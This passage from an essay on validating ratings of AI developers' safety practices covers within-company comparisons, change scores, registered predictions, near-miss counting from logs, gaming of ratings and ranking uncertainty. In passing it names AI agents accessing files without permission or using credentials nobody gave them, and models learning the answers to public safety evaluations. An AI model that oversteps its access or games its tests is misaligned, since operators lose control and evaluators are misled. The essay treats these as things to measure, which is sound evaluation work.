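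Suppose a rater scores eight teams at each of nine companies, and the outcome is, for example, how many times per thousand tasks a team's agents try to access files without permission. If the rater compares each team only with others at the same company, the 72 teams provide about as much information as 64 unrelated ones. That is enough to detect a correlation of 0.37 between scores and outcomes with 80% power.

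This design removes the effect of anything that all of a company's teams share. If the company coaches everyone to exaggerate by half a point, every team's score rises by half a point and the differences between teams stay the same. The company's openness about incidents doesn't affect the comparison either, as long as every team records them under the same rules. Payne and colleagues chose a single company partly because all its sites defined incidents the same way.

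Interviewing each of 72 teams three times would cost about $1.6 million, at the earlier estimate of $7,200 for each of the 216 interviews. The companies would also have to share outcome data for each team, which an embedded assessor could collect more easily than a visiting rater. Teams that use the same tools and security systems may differ too little for a useful comparison. If the scores did predict which teams have fewer problems, that would support the scoring grid, but it wouldn't prove that a company with a 4 is safer than one with a 3.

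### Following companies over time

A rater could also check whether a company's outcomes improve after its score rises. Comparing a company with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as size or country.

The difficulty is that changes are noisier than levels. If each year's score has a reliability of 0.75 and the scores from two successive years correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the change is

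(0.75 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.375

Changes in the score are therefore only half as reliable as the scores themselves. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, for example, surveyed manufacturing employees at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. Changes in safety climate correlated at 0.56 with changes in behaviour, but the correlation was not statistically significant. A correlation that large fails to reach the 5% level only with about a dozen observations or fewer, so the study was too small to show whether the two change together.

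AI developers provide few changes to study. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, five of the eight companies in both editions changed grade, three of them by a single notch. Learning much from changes like these would require many more editions and graders who apply the same standard each time. The method would be most useful after a large, sudden change, such as a company giving its safety committee a veto for the first time.

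### Registering predictions in advance

With 12 practices and five outcomes, a rater can calculate 60 correlations. Even if the ratings were unrelated to the outcomes, about three correlations would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance, and a rater who wanted a favorable result could publish only those. To prevent this, the rater can publicly register a prediction before the outcome data exist. The prediction should specify the practice, the outcome, the period, how to treat missing data, and which result would count as a failure.

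For example, a rater could publish a prediction that companies scoring at least 4 in January on checks before release will have lower average break rates on Gray Swan's tests of biological safeguards, over all models they release that year, than companies scoring below 3. The rater then has to report if the prediction fails, and readers don't need to wonder how many other comparisons the rater tried.

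Evidence from registered predictions can also build up over repeated tests. The chance of picking the top two of four companies by luck is one in six. The chance of doing so in two tests would be one in 36 if the tests were independent. They wouldn't be quite independent, because a company's successive models share engineers and safeguards, but a rating whose predictions kept proving correct for several years would deserve more trust than any single correlation from nine companies.

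### Counting near misses without rewarding silence

Near misses are frequent enough to help with statistical power, but counting staff reports would repeat the hospital problem, because the count would depend on people's willingness to report. A rater could instead run the same search through every company's logs, for example for agents using credentials that nobody had given them, and then check how many of those events staff had reported.

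Suppose companies A and B ran the same number of agent tasks last year. The logs contain 75 such events at A and 100 at B. A's staff reported 60 of theirs (80%), and B's staff reported 10 (10%). A had fewer events, but would look six times worse if the companies were compared by reports alone.

The number of events in the logs measures how often agents misbehave, so it is a reasonable outcome for testing the rating. The share of those events that staff reported is evidence about practice, and could help score the item on incidents and near misses. A rater shouldn't use that share for both scoring and testing, because the test would then partly compare the rating with itself. The count from the logs is also incomplete, since a search can only find kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to look for.

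### When companies learn to score well

Once a rating matters to customers or governments, some companies will raise their scores without improving their safety practices. A rating that predicted outcomes last year may then stop predicting them.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its minimum standard for safeguards when they buy AI systems. A developer at risk of losing such contracts would have a strong incentive to block the specific attacks in the test. That would make its model safer against those attacks, but possibly no safer against others.

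Testers protect their tests mainly by keeping them secret. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Four of the five evaluations in Artificial Analysis's index are public, so models may learn the answers even if nobody intends it.

A rater can check for gaming by keeping some measures out of the published score. If the average published score across companies rises from 3.0 to 3.8 over two years, while unpublished checks on the same practices rise only from 3.0 to 3.1, companies have probably learned to score well without improving much. If both rise together, the companies' practices have probably improved. The rater would have to replace the unpublished checks regularly, because people who take part in them will tell others what they cover.

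It also helps to repeat the test against outcomes after publishing the ratings, because a relationship found while companies didn't know about the rating may not hold once they do. The WMS largely avoided this problem by hiding its scoring and keeping firms anonymous.

### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

A company ranked third in a league table may not be better than the one ranked fourth. With ten interviews per company, the gap between two companies' scores has a standard error of about 0.32, as in the earlier calculation, so it must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If two companies score 3.4 and 3.2, there is only about a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one is actually better, assuming the rater knew nothing about them beforehand.

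A rater can instead publish a range of places for each company. The best possible place is one plus the number of companies clearly above it, and the worst is the total number of companies minus the number clearly below it. The following example uses five invented companies and a threshold of 0.63 for a clear difference.

| Company | Score | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Range of places |
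|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| B | 3.7 | None | E | 1–4 |
| C | 3.5 | None | E | 1–4 |
| D | 3.2 | A | E | 2–4 |
| E | 2.5 | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

The ordinary ranking would put B second and D fourth, but these interviews aren't enough to tell them apart. The table supports ranking E last and A ahead of D, though the claim about A and D is slightly too strong. Five companies make ten pairs, and the more pairs a rater compares, the more likely it is that one gap will look clear by chance. A stricter threshold that allows for all ten pairs is about 0.9, and at that level A and D overlap too.

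These ranges account for the noise between interviews but not for bias that a company's staff share. If that bias has a variance of 0.2, as in the earlier illustration, the standard error of a gap rises from 0.32 to about 0.71. Two companies would then have to differ by 1.4 points for the gap to be clear, and only A and E do. Until record checks show how large the shared bias is, a rater would do better to publish two or three broad bands than a numbered list, and to include any company on the border between two bands in both.
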